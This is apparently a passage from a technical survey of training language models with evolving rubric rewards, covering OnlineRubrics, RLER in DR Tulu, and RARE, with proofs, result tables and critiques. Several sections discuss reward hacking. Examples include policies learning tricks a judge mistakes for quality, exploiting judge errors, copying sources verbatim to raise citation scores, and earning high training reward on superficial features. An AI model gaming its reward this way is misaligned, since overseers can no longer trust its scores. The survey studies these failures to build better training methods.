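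$$\lVert g_U - g_{R_t} \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs. If a new criterion restores part of this weight, the limit falls.

The proof starts from the fact that the gap between the two gradients is $\mathbb{E}[sY]$. The average of *s* is zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. Subtracting the mean of *Y* therefore changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the typical sizes of its factors, then gives

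$$\lVert g_U - g_{R_t} \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s \rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

Rezaei and colleagues end the proof with $\sqrt{\text{Var}(Y)} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]} = \lVert w_I \rVert_1$, but both equals signs should be $\leq$. The first equality holds only if *Y* averages zero, and the second only if every answer's score differs from its true quality by the full missing weight. Both can hold at once only if nothing is missing. The proposition still holds with the inequalities, because a variance never exceeds the mean square and, with verdicts between 0 and 1, $|Y|$ never exceeds $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$. The bound could be twice as strong, because *Y* lies in an interval of width $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ and its standard deviation cannot exceed half that width.

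The variance is more informative than the final bound because a missing criterion, like one in the rubric, affects the update only when the answers differ on it. Suppose the chest-pain rubric lacks a criterion against false drug warnings that deserves a weight of 0.2, like the other five. Proposition 1 puts the missing weight at 0.2 regardless of the answers. The standard deviation of *Y*, however, is 0.1 if half of the answers contain a false warning and zero if all of them do, in which case the omission does not affect the update.

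### Criteria that do not belong

Proposition 1 assumes that everything in the rubric is part of true quality and has the right weight. A model that writes criteria can get both wrong. Let *S* be the set of added criteria that have nothing to do with quality, with weights $v_k$, and let *I′* be the set of criteria that are still missing. The difference between true quality and the new reward $R'$ is then

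$$U - R' = \sum_{i \in I'} w_i c_i - \sum_{k \in S} v_k c_k$$

and the limit on the gap becomes

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s \rVert^2}\,\left(\lVert w_{I'} \rVert_1 + \lVert v_S \rVert_1\right)$$

Every unsuitable criterion adds its own weight to the error. If the extractor adds the missing 0.2 for false drug warnings but also gives 0.3 for a cheerful closing line, the total error weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If a criterion should have weight *w* but is given *v*, an error of $|w - v|$ remains, so adding the criterion helps only if *v* is less than twice *w*. Repeating an existing criterion also adds error. If 5 points for using glyoxal was right, the 4 extra points from the repeated criterion all count as error.

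Adding a correct criterion can make the update worse, because lowering the upper bound on the gap does not guarantee a smaller gap. Suppose a rubric lacks two equally important criteria, one for detail and one for brevity, and every answer meets exactly one of them. The two omissions cancel out, so they don't harm the update. Adding only the criterion for detail halves the missing weight, but the reward now favours long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar imbalance in rubrics that gave most of their weight to including content. Rezaei and colleagues describe OnlineRubrics as a way to tighten the bound and do not claim that it recovers the true criteria.

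Work on other methods of writing rubrics suggests that unsuitable criteria are a practical problem. The method in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns criteria from experts' comments on documents and refines them repeatedly. When a judge compared the results with reference rubrics in six domains, refinement had improved overall agreement in four. It mainly improved the coverage of important criteria, but in some domains it also added excessive or inappropriate ones. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers, also found that rubrics from leading models were considerably worse than those of human annotators.

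### What training with the new criteria achieved

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in separate runs on everyday prompts and on expert problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, about 3,400 prompts in all. Each run made three passes through its data. OpenAI's o3-mini was the extractor, and GPT-4.1-mini was the judge.

The paper compares OnlineRubrics with the human rubrics alone and with two other ways of extending them. One adds the same "universal requirements" to every prompt. The other gives the extractor a single answer instead of a pair. The next table shows the results of training on everyday prompts. The rubric score covers prompts not used in training, and the other columns are win rates in percent. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, on which each policy's answers are compared with the untrained model's.

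| Reward | Rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human rubrics only | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubrics + universal requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human rubrics + criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
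| OnlineRubrics, initial model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, earlier policy as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

On AlpacaEval, the two variants of OnlineRubrics beat the human rubrics alone by 7.6 and 8.6 points. Much of this lead depends on length, since it falls to 3.5 and 2.4 points under the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. Training on the human rubrics alone produced no gain by this measure, although it raised the ordinary win rate by more than 16 points. The variant that uses an earlier policy as its control is also only 0.1 points ahead of the fixed universal requirements.

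Rezaei and colleagues write in their text that the variant using the initial model achieved both the 55.0 percent and the length-controlled 31.5 percent. According to their table, the other variant achieved the 55.0 percent, so neither variant achieved both.

The gains on expert problems are smaller on the public tests, GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Reward | Rubric score | Win rate | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
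|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.6 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 36.7 | 44.0 | 34.5 | 79.1 |
| Human rubrics only | 39.2 | 51.8 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| Human rubrics + universal requirements | 39.7 | 53.3 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
| Human rubrics + criteria from single answers | 40.9 | 57.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| OnlineRubrics, initial model as control | 41.4 | 61.0 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
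| OnlineRubrics, earlier policy as control | 41.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

The best GPQA score is 1.9 points higher than the score with human rubrics, a difference of about four of the test's 198 questions. On GSM8K the gains are 0.1 and 0.6 points. The tables give no margins of error, so differences this small may be due to chance. The win rate on expert problems rose more clearly, by 9.2 points with the initial model as the control and by 4.7 points with an earlier policy.

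Rezaei and colleagues published *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference abstract reports the same main result as the October 2025 preprint, an improvement of up to 8 percent over static rubrics. The detailed figures here come from the preprint.

### How far to trust the judges

The rubric scores come from a fixed evaluation that contains only human-written criteria, so a policy cannot raise its score just by meeting the criteria that the extractor added in training. The gain of about two points on both datasets is therefore good evidence that the added criteria improved something the annotators cared about. However, GPT-4.1-mini both supplied the reward in training and graded this evaluation, so learning to exploit its mistakes would also have raised the policy's score.

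Rezaei and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini as the judge as a compromise between accuracy and cost. People first graded two to six answers to each of 500 prompts from each dataset. The researchers then measured how well several models' verdicts matched the human ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models averaged 0.811 on everyday prompts and 0.768 on expert problems.

The win rates on the two datasets are a more independent check, because they come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compares answers without seeing a rubric. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, and a policy wins only if it is chosen both times. This is why the untrained model wins only 31.9 percent of comparisons with itself.

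Gemini preferred the trained policies much more often than that, even those trained on the human rubrics alone. Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite with their static, model-written rubrics. The difference may be due partly to who wrote the rubrics and partly to the judges' instructions, since Rezaei and colleagues told Gemini to consider depth and level of detail and to ignore length.

### Two answers or one

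Criteria drawn from single answers gave almost the same rubric scores as criteria drawn from pairs, but did much worse on other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with them scored below the one trained on human rubrics alone, and on GPQA and GSM8K it scored below the untrained model. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that a pair helps the extractor identify what makes one answer better than another. With only one answer, the extractor has nothing to compare, so it may list features that happen to be present but don't matter.

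The experiment does not isolate the effect of comparing answers, because the single answers all came from the initial model. The extractor in that version received no answers from the current policy, so it could not detect tricks the policy learned during training. In OnlineRubrics, every pair included an answer from the current policy. Part of the advantage may therefore come from using current answers rather than from comparing two. A run with single answers from the current policy would separate these effects.

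Comparing pairs can also produce bad criteria. The extractor has to judge which response is better, and the difference it picks out may be a trick the policy has just learned. If it treats a confident tone as expertise, it will write a criterion that rewards the tone. The instruction to look for reward hacking is meant to prevent this, but Rezaei and colleagues do not report how often the extractor recognized such tricks.

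### What the new criteria asked for

To describe the additions, Rezaei and colleagues had a language model compare the initial rubrics with those from the last pass, and sorted the changes into themes. The largest theme was reproducibility and transparency. Practicality made up 8.3 percent of the sample, resistance to gaming 7.7 percent, clear organization 6.6 percent, support from evidence 5.5 percent, and handling of uncertainty 5.0 percent.

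The criteria added to prevent gaming address a weakness of rubrics that mostly reward responses for including content. One requires the policy to avoid needless specification and enumeration, and another requires details to be relevant and backed by evidence. These criteria may explain why OnlineRubrics did better than the human rubrics on the length-controlled test, but Rezaei and colleagues did not check this by training without them.

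But many of the new criteria are hard to judge. In the glyoxal example, one requires the answer to be "concise and focused". Rezaei and colleagues recommend a word limit instead of a vague complaint about length in their instructions for a different baseline, in which a model writes the whole rubric. Another new criterion requires both hazards specific to each stage and safety measures the reader can carry out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges most often give undeserved credit on criteria with several parts, like this one. The additions may fill gaps in the rubric but also give the policy more judging errors to exploit.

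### Whether the new criteria separate the answers

GRPO uses only differences within the response group, and a difference between two policies may not appear there. Suppose the initial model never names the warning signs of a heart attack and the current policy always does. The extractor may turn this difference into a sensible criterion, but all 16 answers in the group already meet it, so it is saturated from the start. If the new criterion instead describes a quality that only the initial model's answer had, it also gives no signal until one of the 16 answers meets it.

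An earlier copy of the policy should write answers more like the current ones, so the differences between its answers and the current ones may be closer to the differences within the group. The results don't show a clear advantage for this variant, which did slightly better on both rubric scores, on Arena-Hard and on GPQA, but worse on the length-controlled and expert win rates.

Rezaei and colleagues do not report how many new criteria separated the 16 answers, or how many old ones had stopped doing so. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports such a count for medical prompts, where all answers received the same verdict on 53 to 61 percent of the criteria, depending on the policy. Tian and colleagues record when every answer in a group first earns full credit on each initial criterion. OnlineRubrics improved results by adding criteria, but without similar figures it is unclear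 whether the new criteria restored a signal lost to saturation or corrected rubrics that were incomplete from the beginning.

Training a new policy on the final rubric, with no further changes to it, could help tell these explanations apart. If the original rubric was merely incomplete, the new policy should do about as well as the one trained while the rubric was changing. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports such a test for another system that revises criteria during training. The final rubric alone raised the score on HealthBench-Hard from 8.83 to 9.04, compared with 13.02 for the full method. On a dental benchmark, MMOral-OPG, it raised the score from 20.59 to 21.78, compared with 26.35. These increases are 5.0 and 20.7 percent of the full method's gains, which suggests that the order of the changes mattered. Rezaei and colleagues did not run this test on OnlineRubrics, and MetaRubric also rewrites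 existing criteria, so its result may not apply.

In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that pairwise methods use only the current evidence and then discard it, so the extractor cannot tell whether a fault has appeared before or whether an earlier criterion against it failed. Their system stores past analyses and revisions and consults them before changing the rubric. In their experiments, it did better with this memory than without it.

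### A weaker result in a second laboratory

Rezaei and colleagues tested only one policy, with 7 billion parameters. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of OnlineRubrics on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as a baseline for their own method. They trained on HealthBench and tested on its hardest cases. Training with OnlineRubrics lowered the smaller policy's score from 12.62 to 5.92, while training with the physicians' static rubrics raised it to 15.82. The larger policy scored 20.23 with OnlineRubrics and 20.47 with static rubrics.

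The version that Ding and colleagues tested differs from the original in ways that could explain the failure. Judging by their count of model calls, they appear to have made one comparison per prompt at each step, where Rezaei and colleagues made eight, and their policy wrote four answers instead of 16. They also added new criteria to a pool that kept growing, so an unsuitable criterion could continue to distort the reward long after the comparison that produced it. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the larger policy did slightly better with OnlineRubrics than with static rubrics on FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions. The smaller policy's collapse may therefore be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect from the extra error term when unsuitable criteria accumulate.

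## DR Tulu: a changing pool of criteria for each research question

Added criteria can keep distorting the reward if nobody removes them, which may have happened when Ding and colleagues ran OnlineRubrics with a growing pool. Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER) keeps at most five added criteria for each prompt and discards those that no longer distinguish between the answers. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used RLER to train DR Tulu-8B, an open model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. A revised version of the paper appeared at ICML in 2026 as *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*.

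A fixed rubric works poorly for such reports. A model that writes criteria from memory may get facts wrong or miss recent ones, and the policy's searches can find evidence that no criterion mentions. RLER therefore has the rubric writer compare several finished reports and the search results behind them. This gives the writer information that the policy lacks while answering, since each report draws only on its own searches.

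### Where the criteria come from

Before training, Shao and colleagues run a search for each question and give the top ten results to a language model, which writes at least five essential criteria. These initial criteria stay in the rubric for the whole run. About 4,000 of the 9,000 training prompts came from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset and kept its rubrics.

During training, GPT-4.1 reads the question, the current rubric and all eight answers in the response group, including their search results, and proposes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant knowledge that the rubric doesn't yet cover. For example, if only one of eight reports on a drug cites a recent trial, a new criterion can require that trial's result.

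Negative criteria describe faults. The examples in Ai2's announcement of the model, *DR Tulu*, are copying retrieved text word for word, padding an answer with irrelevant material, and piling up citations without synthesis. The instructions tell the writer to penalize active mistakes, not missing strengths, to never write the same criterion in both positive and negative form, and to add nothing if the rubric is already comprehensive.

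The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each criterion a verdict $c_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the rubric score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Negative criteria have negative weights, so a report with enough faults can score below zero. RLER also adds smaller rewards for correct format, searching and accurate citations.

Shao and colleagues checked whether search made the criteria more specific. They call a criterion assertive if it specifies a fact that the answer should contain. A criterion that only requires the answer to explain a topic is not assertive, and a judge may mark it as met even if the explanation is false. They used a version of GPT-4o with web search to classify the criteria and check their facts.

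| Rubric | Share of assertive criteria | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 0 | n/a |
| Written from memory | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Initial criteria, based on search | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Evolving criteria | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the check excluded claims it could neither confirm nor refute. If a report repeats an obscure error from a web page and the writer turns that error into a criterion, the check would probably miss it.

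### How the pool changes

At each training step, the policy answers 32 prompts eight times each. The new criteria for a prompt join its pool immediately, and the judge uses them to score the same eight answers they were generated from. After GRPO updates the policy, RLER computes the standard deviation of the eight scores on each added criterion. It deletes the criteria with a standard deviation of zero and keeps the five with the largest standard deviations.

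Unlike the extractor in OnlineRubrics, RLER's writer compares the same answers that GRPO compares. A criterion affects the update if it describes a real difference between those answers and the judge applies it correctly.

However, the pool for any one question changes slowly. The final run took 4,000 steps and went through the prompts 14.5 times, so about 275 steps passed between visits to the same prompt. At each visit, only the newly written criteria reflect the policy's current behavior. By the time RLER applies a surviving criterion again, the policy has changed considerably and may satisfy it every time.

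### Python code in a literature survey

Shao and colleagues demonstrate negative criteria in a small experiment with a single prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, to write a survey paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplies a language model with retrieved documents. The initial rubric's only criterion required the answer to mention the first paper that proposed RAG. One run kept this rubric, and the other added evolving criteria.

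Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. One is a script that loads survey responses from a file, removes duplicates and measures how similar the responses are, apparently because the model took "survey" to mean a questionnaire. It ends with the claim that the code creates a survey about RAG. Few people would think to forbid this in advance. In the run with evolving criteria, the rubric writer added negative criteria against irrelevant code, and answers with code became rarer than in the static run.

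This shows that the writer can notice an unforeseen fault, but it is weak evidence about reward hacking. Writing code did not help satisfy the initial criterion, and Shao and colleagues describe it as a known habit of Qwen models. The positive criteria may also have helped eliminate it, since a script that processes questionnaires contains nothing about recent research. The paper also mentions a clearer exploit, copying sources word for word to raise the citation score, but Shao and colleagues measured the effect of negative criteria only for code.

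RLER deletes a negative criterion as soon as it has fully worked. For example, once none of the eight answers contains code, they all get the same score on the criterion against it, so the criterion's standard deviation is zero. If code returns later, the rubric writer has to detect it again. The standard deviation is also zero when all eight answers share a fault, so RLER deletes the criterion against that fault when the fault is most common. The rubric writer might not propose such a criterion at all, because its instructions exclude anything that applies equally to all the answers.

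### Results on four benchmarks

Before RLER, Qwen3-8B learned to search and cite through supervised training on about 16,000 example research sessions, most of them written by GPT-5. Shao and colleagues then tested the model on four benchmarks that require long answers and use rubrics that people wrote or checked: ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA, DeepResearchBench and HealthBench. ScholarQA-CS2 asks for summaries of scientific literature and bases half of its score on citations. ResearchQA also covers scientific research, and DeepResearchBench covers general topics.

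| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu, supervised training only | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| DR Tulu after RLER | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

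(The paper prints 53.9 as the average after supervised training, but the four scores average 54.5.)

DR Tulu beats Tongyi, the strongest earlier open model in the comparison, by 15.6 points on average. Most of this lead comes from ScholarQA-CS2, where Tongyi is 41.8 points behind because it provides no citations and so scores zero on the citation half of the test. DR Tulu leads by only 2.9 and 2.4 points on that benchmark's two content measures. It leads by 4.8 to 9.0 points on the other three benchmarks.

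DR Tulu's average lead over OpenAI Deep Research is 0.7 points and depends entirely on ScholarQA-CS2, since OpenAI's system did better on the other three benchmarks. OpenAI's reported ScholarQA-CS2 score of 79.6 may also be a misprint, because its four component scores average 76.9, while the other systems' components match their totals. If 76.9 is correct, DR Tulu's average lead would be about twice as large. The OpenAI scores on HealthBench and ResearchQA come from samples of 100 questions because running the system was expensive.

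Reinforcement learning raised the supervised model's four scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points, with an average gain of 11.1. These gains reflect the whole stage, including the initial criteria and the extra rewards as well as the changing criteria. The citation reward trained the policy directly on citations. On ScholarQA-CS2, citation precision rose by 25.2 points and citation recall by 20.0, while the two content measures rose by 11.0 and 7.8.

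To test the role of the citation reward, Shao and colleagues continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. The average was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. Progress after step 650 therefore didn't depend on the reward, but both runs had already trained with it until then. In the final run, Shao and colleagues switched it off after step 650 and turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped.

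### What the evolving criteria added

Shao and colleagues' November 2025 preprint best isolates the effect of the evolving criteria in an experiment with two training runs. Both started from the same intermediate supervised model and lasted 650 steps. One used only the initial search-based criteria, and the other added evolving ones.

| Training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
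|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 76.1 | 34.3 | 67.8 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| Static search-based criteria | 83.2 | 39.3 | 67.8 | 39.0 | 57.3 |
| Static and evolving criteria | 84.9 | 38.9 | 68.7 | 40.2 | 58.2 |

The static criteria raised the average by 3.1 points, and the evolving criteria added another 0.9. In a separate comparison of static rubrics over 500 steps, training with search-based criteria gave an average 1.5 points higher than training with criteria written from memory. So in these short runs, grounding the rubric in search results helped more than changing it during training.

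The table gives no margins of error, but another test allows a rough estimate. When GPT-4.1 answered the same questions twice, its scores differed by an average of 17.1 points per question on HealthBench and 9.8 on ResearchQA. If these differences are roughly normally distributed, answering all the questions again would typically shift the average score by about 0.7 points on HealthBench and 0.4 on ResearchQA. The loss of 0.4 points on HealthBench could therefore easily be chance. The gain of 0.9 on ResearchQA is about twice the typical shift, though that estimate leaves out any variation between training runs. ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearchBench use only 100 questions each, so their averages are probably noisier.

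Shao and colleagues expect the advantage of evolving criteria to grow with longer training. This is plausible, because 650 steps cover the full set of prompts fewer than two and a half times. Extending the final run from 1,900 to 4,000 steps raised its average from 63.7 to 65.6, but there was no equally long run with static criteria to show how much of that gain came from the changing criteria.

The ablation also changes several things at once. The second run had more criteria per prompt, and the new ones contained facts that the policy's searches had found. A developer could separate these effects by writing extra criteria from the supervised model's answers and freezing them. Shao and colleagues also did not examine the selection rule by itself, which a developer could test by keeping five criteria at random instead of the five with the largest spread.

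### What ranking by spread selects for

The standard deviation measures how much the answers differ on a criterion, regardless of whether the difference matters. With eight answers, the main cases are:

| Verdicts on the eight answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Four get full credit, four get none | 0.50 |
| Seven get full credit, one gets none | 0.33 |
| Four get full credit, four get half | 0.25 |
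| All get the same | 0 |

A criterion that splits the group in half ranks highest. Suppose four of eight reports open with a summary and one invents a source. Scores on a criterion that asks for an opening summary have a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for a criterion against invented sources. If five style criteria each split the group evenly, they fill the pool and exclude the criterion against invented sources. The ranking would be the same even if readers disagreed about whether a summary was desirable.

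The standard deviation is also the same whether the better or the worse answers meet the criterion. RLER could check whether answers that score well on each new criterion also score well on the initial ones. Strong disagreement between the scores would be a reason to inspect the new criterion, but not to delete it automatically, because a criterion that corrects a bias in the original rubric should rank answers differently.

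Judge errors also create spread in the scores. Suppose all eight answers meet a criterion, but the judge wrongly denies credit 5 percent of the time, independently for each answer. At least one answer then loses credit in about a third of cases. In those cases the criterion has a standard deviation of 0.33 or more, so it outranks one on which four answers deserve full credit and four deserve half. If the judge had been consistent, RLER would have deleted the criterion as saturated. Ambiguous criteria get the same boost in rank, because a judge that can't apply them reliably will score equally good answers differently.

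The main safeguard against poor criteria is the instruction to the rubric writer to produce criteria that separate good answers from bad ones and to exclude generic requirements. Trivial additions also do limited harm because they can't displace the initial criteria. But once a criterion is in the pool, nothing checks whether it is sound, and a mistaken one can survive for as long as the answers differ on it.

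When Shao and colleagues skipped the supervised stage, the policy earned a higher training reward than the one that started from the supervised model, but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suggest that when every answer is poor, the judge may reward superficial features because there are no real differences in quality. Ranking criteria by the spread of their scores would keep the ones that reward those features.

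Yang and colleagues raised the same concern after testing POW3R, which gives such criteria extra weight. Tian and colleagues adapted RLER, and their version did worse than a static rubric on script writing. They use the scores differently, replacing a criterion only when every answer meets it.

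## RARE: replacing only the criteria that every response satisfies

Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Rubric Evolution (RARE) changes rubrics more conservatively than RLER. It replaces a criterion only when every current answer gets full credit on it, so it cannot remove one on which the answers still score differently. Tian and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba, published the method in October 2026 and tested it mainly on video scripts. A script has to contain what the user asked for and tell a coherent story that a crew could film, and many different scripts can do both.

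### What may change and what stays

The policy writes eight scripts for each query, and the judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores them on three to eight criteria. Each criterion has its own maximum score, and the rubric defines what a script must do to earn each lower score. A criterion becomes eligible for replacement when all eight scripts earn its maximum score.

GPT-5.4 then compares the scripts, identifies the better and weaker ones, and writes up to three new criteria for differences that the remaining rubric does not cover. Each new criterion has the same maximum score as the one it replaces. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria, and GRPO uses the revised totals immediately. RARE keeps the revised rubric for the next time the query comes up.

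Let $s_{ij}$ be the points of script *i* on criterion *j*, $m_j$ the maximum, *U* the set of replaced criteria and $s'_{ij}$ the points on their replacements. The revised reward is

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in U} s'_{ij} + \sum_{j \notin U} s_{ij}}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Since every script had full points on the replaced criteria, this equals

$$\tilde r_i = r_i - \frac{\sum_{j \in U} (m_j - s'_{ij})}{\sum_j m_j}$$

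A revision can therefore never raise a script's score. It adds to the training signal only if it lowers some scores more than others.

RARE also keeps criteria that all eight scripts fail, since the policy may still learn to meet them. If it replaced them too, the rubric would gradually lose the criteria that are hardest for the policy. RARE also keeps a criterion on which every script earns one point out of two.

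A new criterion is not always the right fix when every response gets full marks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoRS* that scores can cluster because the criteria are too generic or because the scoring method compresses real differences. Generic criteria need rewriting and compressed scores need a different scoring method, but RARE responds to both with a new criterion.

### From required elements to causal explanation

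In the paper's ghost-story example, all eight scripts got full credit for covering the elements the query required. GPT-5.4 replaced this criterion with one about causal explanation, and the judge scored the scripts again. The paper shows four of the results. One script got full credit because its ending explained the earlier clues, and two got partial credit for incomplete explanations. The fourth got no credit because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

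Suppose these four scripts are the whole group, they tie on everything else, and the criterion is worth two points. Their scores on it change from 2, 2, 2 and 2 to 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the advantages used in training change from 0 for all four to 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

The scores on the other criteria stay the same, but their influence on the update can change. Suppose the rubric also has a two-point criterion for humour, which only the fourth script meets. Before the revision, that script's advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Afterwards, the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 2, and the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The well-explained script now scores the same as the funny one, which seems right if the two qualities deserve equal weight. RARE gives them equal weight because a new criterion always gets the old one's points, regardless of its importance.

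### Results on 596 test queries

Tian and colleagues built their dataset from 930 videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed a script from each video, and GPT-5.4 wrote five to seven queries that could have led to the script. This produced 5,989 pairs of queries and scripts. They used 596 of these pairs for testing, and no video contributed to both training and testing. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately for 2D animation, 3D or stop-motion animation, and live action, making two passes through each training set.

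The static and evolving runs started from the same rubrics. GPT-5.4 wrote these rubrics after comparing eight scripts from the untrained model, and was instructed to leave out requirements that nearly all the scripts met. The static criteria therefore suited the model well at the start of training.

For the test, GPT-5.4 scored one script per query from 0 to 2 on twelve fixed metrics, such as requirement coverage, causal logic and pacing. The table gives the totals on a scale of 100.

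| Training | 2D | 3D or stop-motion | Live action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.51 | 64.63 | 60.83 | 63.66 |
| Static rubric for each query | 74.70 | 72.94 | 68.29 | 71.98 |
| RARE, criteria that look for flaws | 78.25 | 76.84 | 72.31 | 75.80 |
| RARE, criteria that look for qualities | 76.37 | 75.59 | 69.91 | 73.96 |
| RARE, both kinds | 77.09 | 75.67 | 71.13 | 74.63 |
| Static rubric shared by all queries | 75.41 | 74.44 | 68.59 | 72.81 |
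| RARE, shared rubric | 76.27 | 75.56 | 69.84 | 73.89 |

Training with static rubrics raised the average score by 8.32 points over the untrained model, and replacing saturated criteria with flaw-seeking ones added another 3.82 points. In live action, the largest gains over the static rubric were in shot feasibility, which rose from 56.0 to 64.7, and causal logic, which rose from 43.1 to 50.3. The gain in causal logic is consistent with many revisions resembling the ghost-story example.

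Tian and colleagues describe the reinforcement-learning scores as averages over four training runs but don't report the spread between runs. The detailed scores look more like results from single runs. With 167 live-action test queries, each scored in whole points from 0 to 2, a metric's score would move in steps of 0.30 for one run and about 0.07 for an average of four. All 24 live-action scores for the static and flaw-seeking policies fall on the coarser steps, and they average exactly to the totals in the table. If the totals come from single runs, differences of a point or so could be due to chance. The gain of 3.82 points is harder to attribute to chance, since it is between 3.5 and 4.1 points for each type of video.

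### When the rubric writer also grades the test

GPT-5.4 wrote the queries, the initial rubrics and the replacement criteria, and it also scored the test. It may miss the same flaws that its criteria miss, or favor the kind of script they encourage. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) suspected such an effect in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, where GPT-4o preferred summaries from a policy trained with a scoring prompt that GPT-4o had helped write. Another policy's summaries were closer to human-written ones, but Kim and colleagues did not test the explanation further.

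Several results suggest that this overlap does not explain all of RARE's gain. In blind comparisons on all 596 queries, Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the flaw-seeking policy to the static one for every type of video. More than 80 percent of the preferences stayed the same when the scripts appeared in the opposite order.

Five doctoral students in computer science also compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy had written them. Each pair received three ratings. The flaw-seeking policy won 38 pairs, the static one won 13, and the other nine were ties or had no majority. If each of these nine counts as half a win, the flaw-seeking policy scores 70.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60.0 to 80.8 percent. The raters agreed fairly well with one another, but they were not screenwriters. All the scripts also came from one training run per video type, so the interval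 does not include variation between runs.

The human comparison supports the claim that RARE improved on the static rubric. It did not include the quality-seeking or mixed versions, so the ranking of the three kinds of replacement depends on GPT-5.4 alone.

The comparison with large models is less reliable. The trained 4-billion-parameter policy beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by more than eight points when GPT-5.4 grades the scripts, but many of Claude's scripts probably reached the 8,192-token limit and stopped before the end. The grading instructions give an incomplete script zero for requirement coverage, pacing and the ending, and these are Claude's three lowest live-action scores, at 34, 17 and 25. Claude scored 85 on causal logic, compared with 50 for the trained policy.

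### One revision in isolation, and other kinds of writing

Tian and colleagues also tested a version of RARE that revises one rubric shared by all queries for a type of video. It revises the rubric five times per run, at even intervals, using 12 to 16 representative scripts from the latest three training steps each time. In this version, GPT-5.4 can also revise criteria that aren't saturated. It makes easy criteria stricter and rewrites those that are too hard as simpler steps towards the same goal. A revision takes effect only if it gives the representative scripts at least two different scores and changes their average score by no more than 0.35 on a scale of 0 to 1.

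The shared rubric let the researchers test the effect of a single revision. At the first accepted revision for each type of video, they split training into two branches with the same model, optimizer state and order of prompts. One branch kept the old rubric and the other used the new one, with no further revisions for 20 steps. On the fixed test, the new rubric's average advantage grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20, when it was positive for all three types.

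This is cleaner evidence than a comparison of complete runs because the branches differed only in the rubric. But it covers only three early revisions of shared rubrics, and it provides little evidence about the per-query replacements that gave the largest gains.

Results on other kinds of writing are positive but smaller. Tian and colleagues trained one static and one flaw-seeking policy on each of two other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the WritingBench tests, and Prometheus 2, an open grading model, judged the BiGGen Bench tests, so GPT-5.4 did not grade policies trained on its own criteria.

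| Benchmark | No training | Static | RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, 1 to 10 | 8.22 | 8.26 | 8.34 |
| BiGGen Bench, 1 to 5 | 4.035 | 4.152 | 4.259 |

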